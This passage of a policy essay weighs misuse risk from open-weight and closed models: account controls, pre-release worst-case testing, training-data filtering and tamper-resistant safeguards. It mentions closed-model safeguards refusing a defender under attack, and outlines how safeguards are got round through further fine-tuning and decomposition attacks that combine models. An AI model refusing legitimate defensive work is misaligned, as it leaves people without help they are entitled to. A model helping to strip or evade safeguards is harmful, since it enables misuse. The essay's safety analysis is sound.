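Controls can also slow down defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, came under attack in 2026, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used a GLM model to defend itself. Programmes that give verified defenders fuller access are meant to prevent this, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

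Attackers also have reason to keep using closed models for their speed and tools. RedMonk found that closed models are faster and make things up less often. This matters in a long intrusion, where an agent may take thousands of steps and one invented detail can waste hours. But much of the speed comes from data centres, which companies that host open models also have. The open model Kimi K3 also costs about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker who doesn't need the best model has a good reason to choose it.

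RedMonk thinks that raw ability matters less than whether a model is good enough for the job. It defines "good enough" as the level of the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025, and estimates that open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. By the same reasoning, a fraudster whose task needs only a model of that level can use an open-weight one, so OpenAI's safeguards on Astra hardly matter for that task.

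Providers would therefore do best to concentrate their strictest account controls on help that open-weight models can't yet give. That would mean regularly testing which tasks those models can do and relaxing controls that no longer delay anybody. Controls on ordinary tasks can still catch careless people and help investigators afterwards, but those benefits justify only a much smaller burden on honest customers.

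Account controls may also affect the size of the gap. Moonshot and DeepSeek make some of the leading open-weight models, and Anthropic accuses both of training on Claude's answers. If this copying speeds up their progress, stopping it would lengthen the assisted period for many tasks at once. How much the copying contributes is disputed, including for Kimi K3.

### What can developers do before release?

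Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, its developer has to do most of the safety work before publishing it.

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how much harm it could do if misused. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added at most a little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology.

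A test like this can become out of date even if the model doesn't change. Brown and colleagues tested gpt-oss together with GPT-5.2, which nobody could have done when OpenAI released gpt-oss because GPT-5.2 didn't exist yet. Jones and colleagues had already argued that developers should look for dangers beyond those a model poses on its own.

The developer of a new hosted model is better placed to run such combined tests, because it can try its model with the best open-weight models available and tighten its safeguards if the results are bad. It can also repeat the tests whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. The developer of an open-weight model has only one chance to test and adjust its safeguards, before release, and has to guess which hosted models its users will have next year.

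Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This safeguard is much harder to remove than a refusal, because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge.

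But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. In a decomposition attack, a hosted model's answers could supply that information. Filtering therefore probably hinders someone who has only the open-weight model more than someone who combines it with a stronger one. It would also be harder to apply to cybersecurity, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

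Researchers have also tried to make safeguards hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues trained models whose safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this kind of defence again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test could make the defence fail. This is a serious problem because an attacker who has the model's parameters can make as many attempts as they like and keep whichever one works.

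Developers can also run a new model only on their own servers for a while before releasing its weights, which would let them watch for misuse while they can still ban accounts. According to RedMonk, the wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown, but the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial decisions.

All of this depends on the developer's cooperation. In *AI is knocking on banks' doors*, Lee wants developers to test dangerous uses thoroughly before release, but opposes blanket bans on open models because security researchers need the same technology. A country could require its own companies to run such tests. But nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models now come from China, so an American or South Korean law would not cover most of them, and China would have to adopt similar rules.
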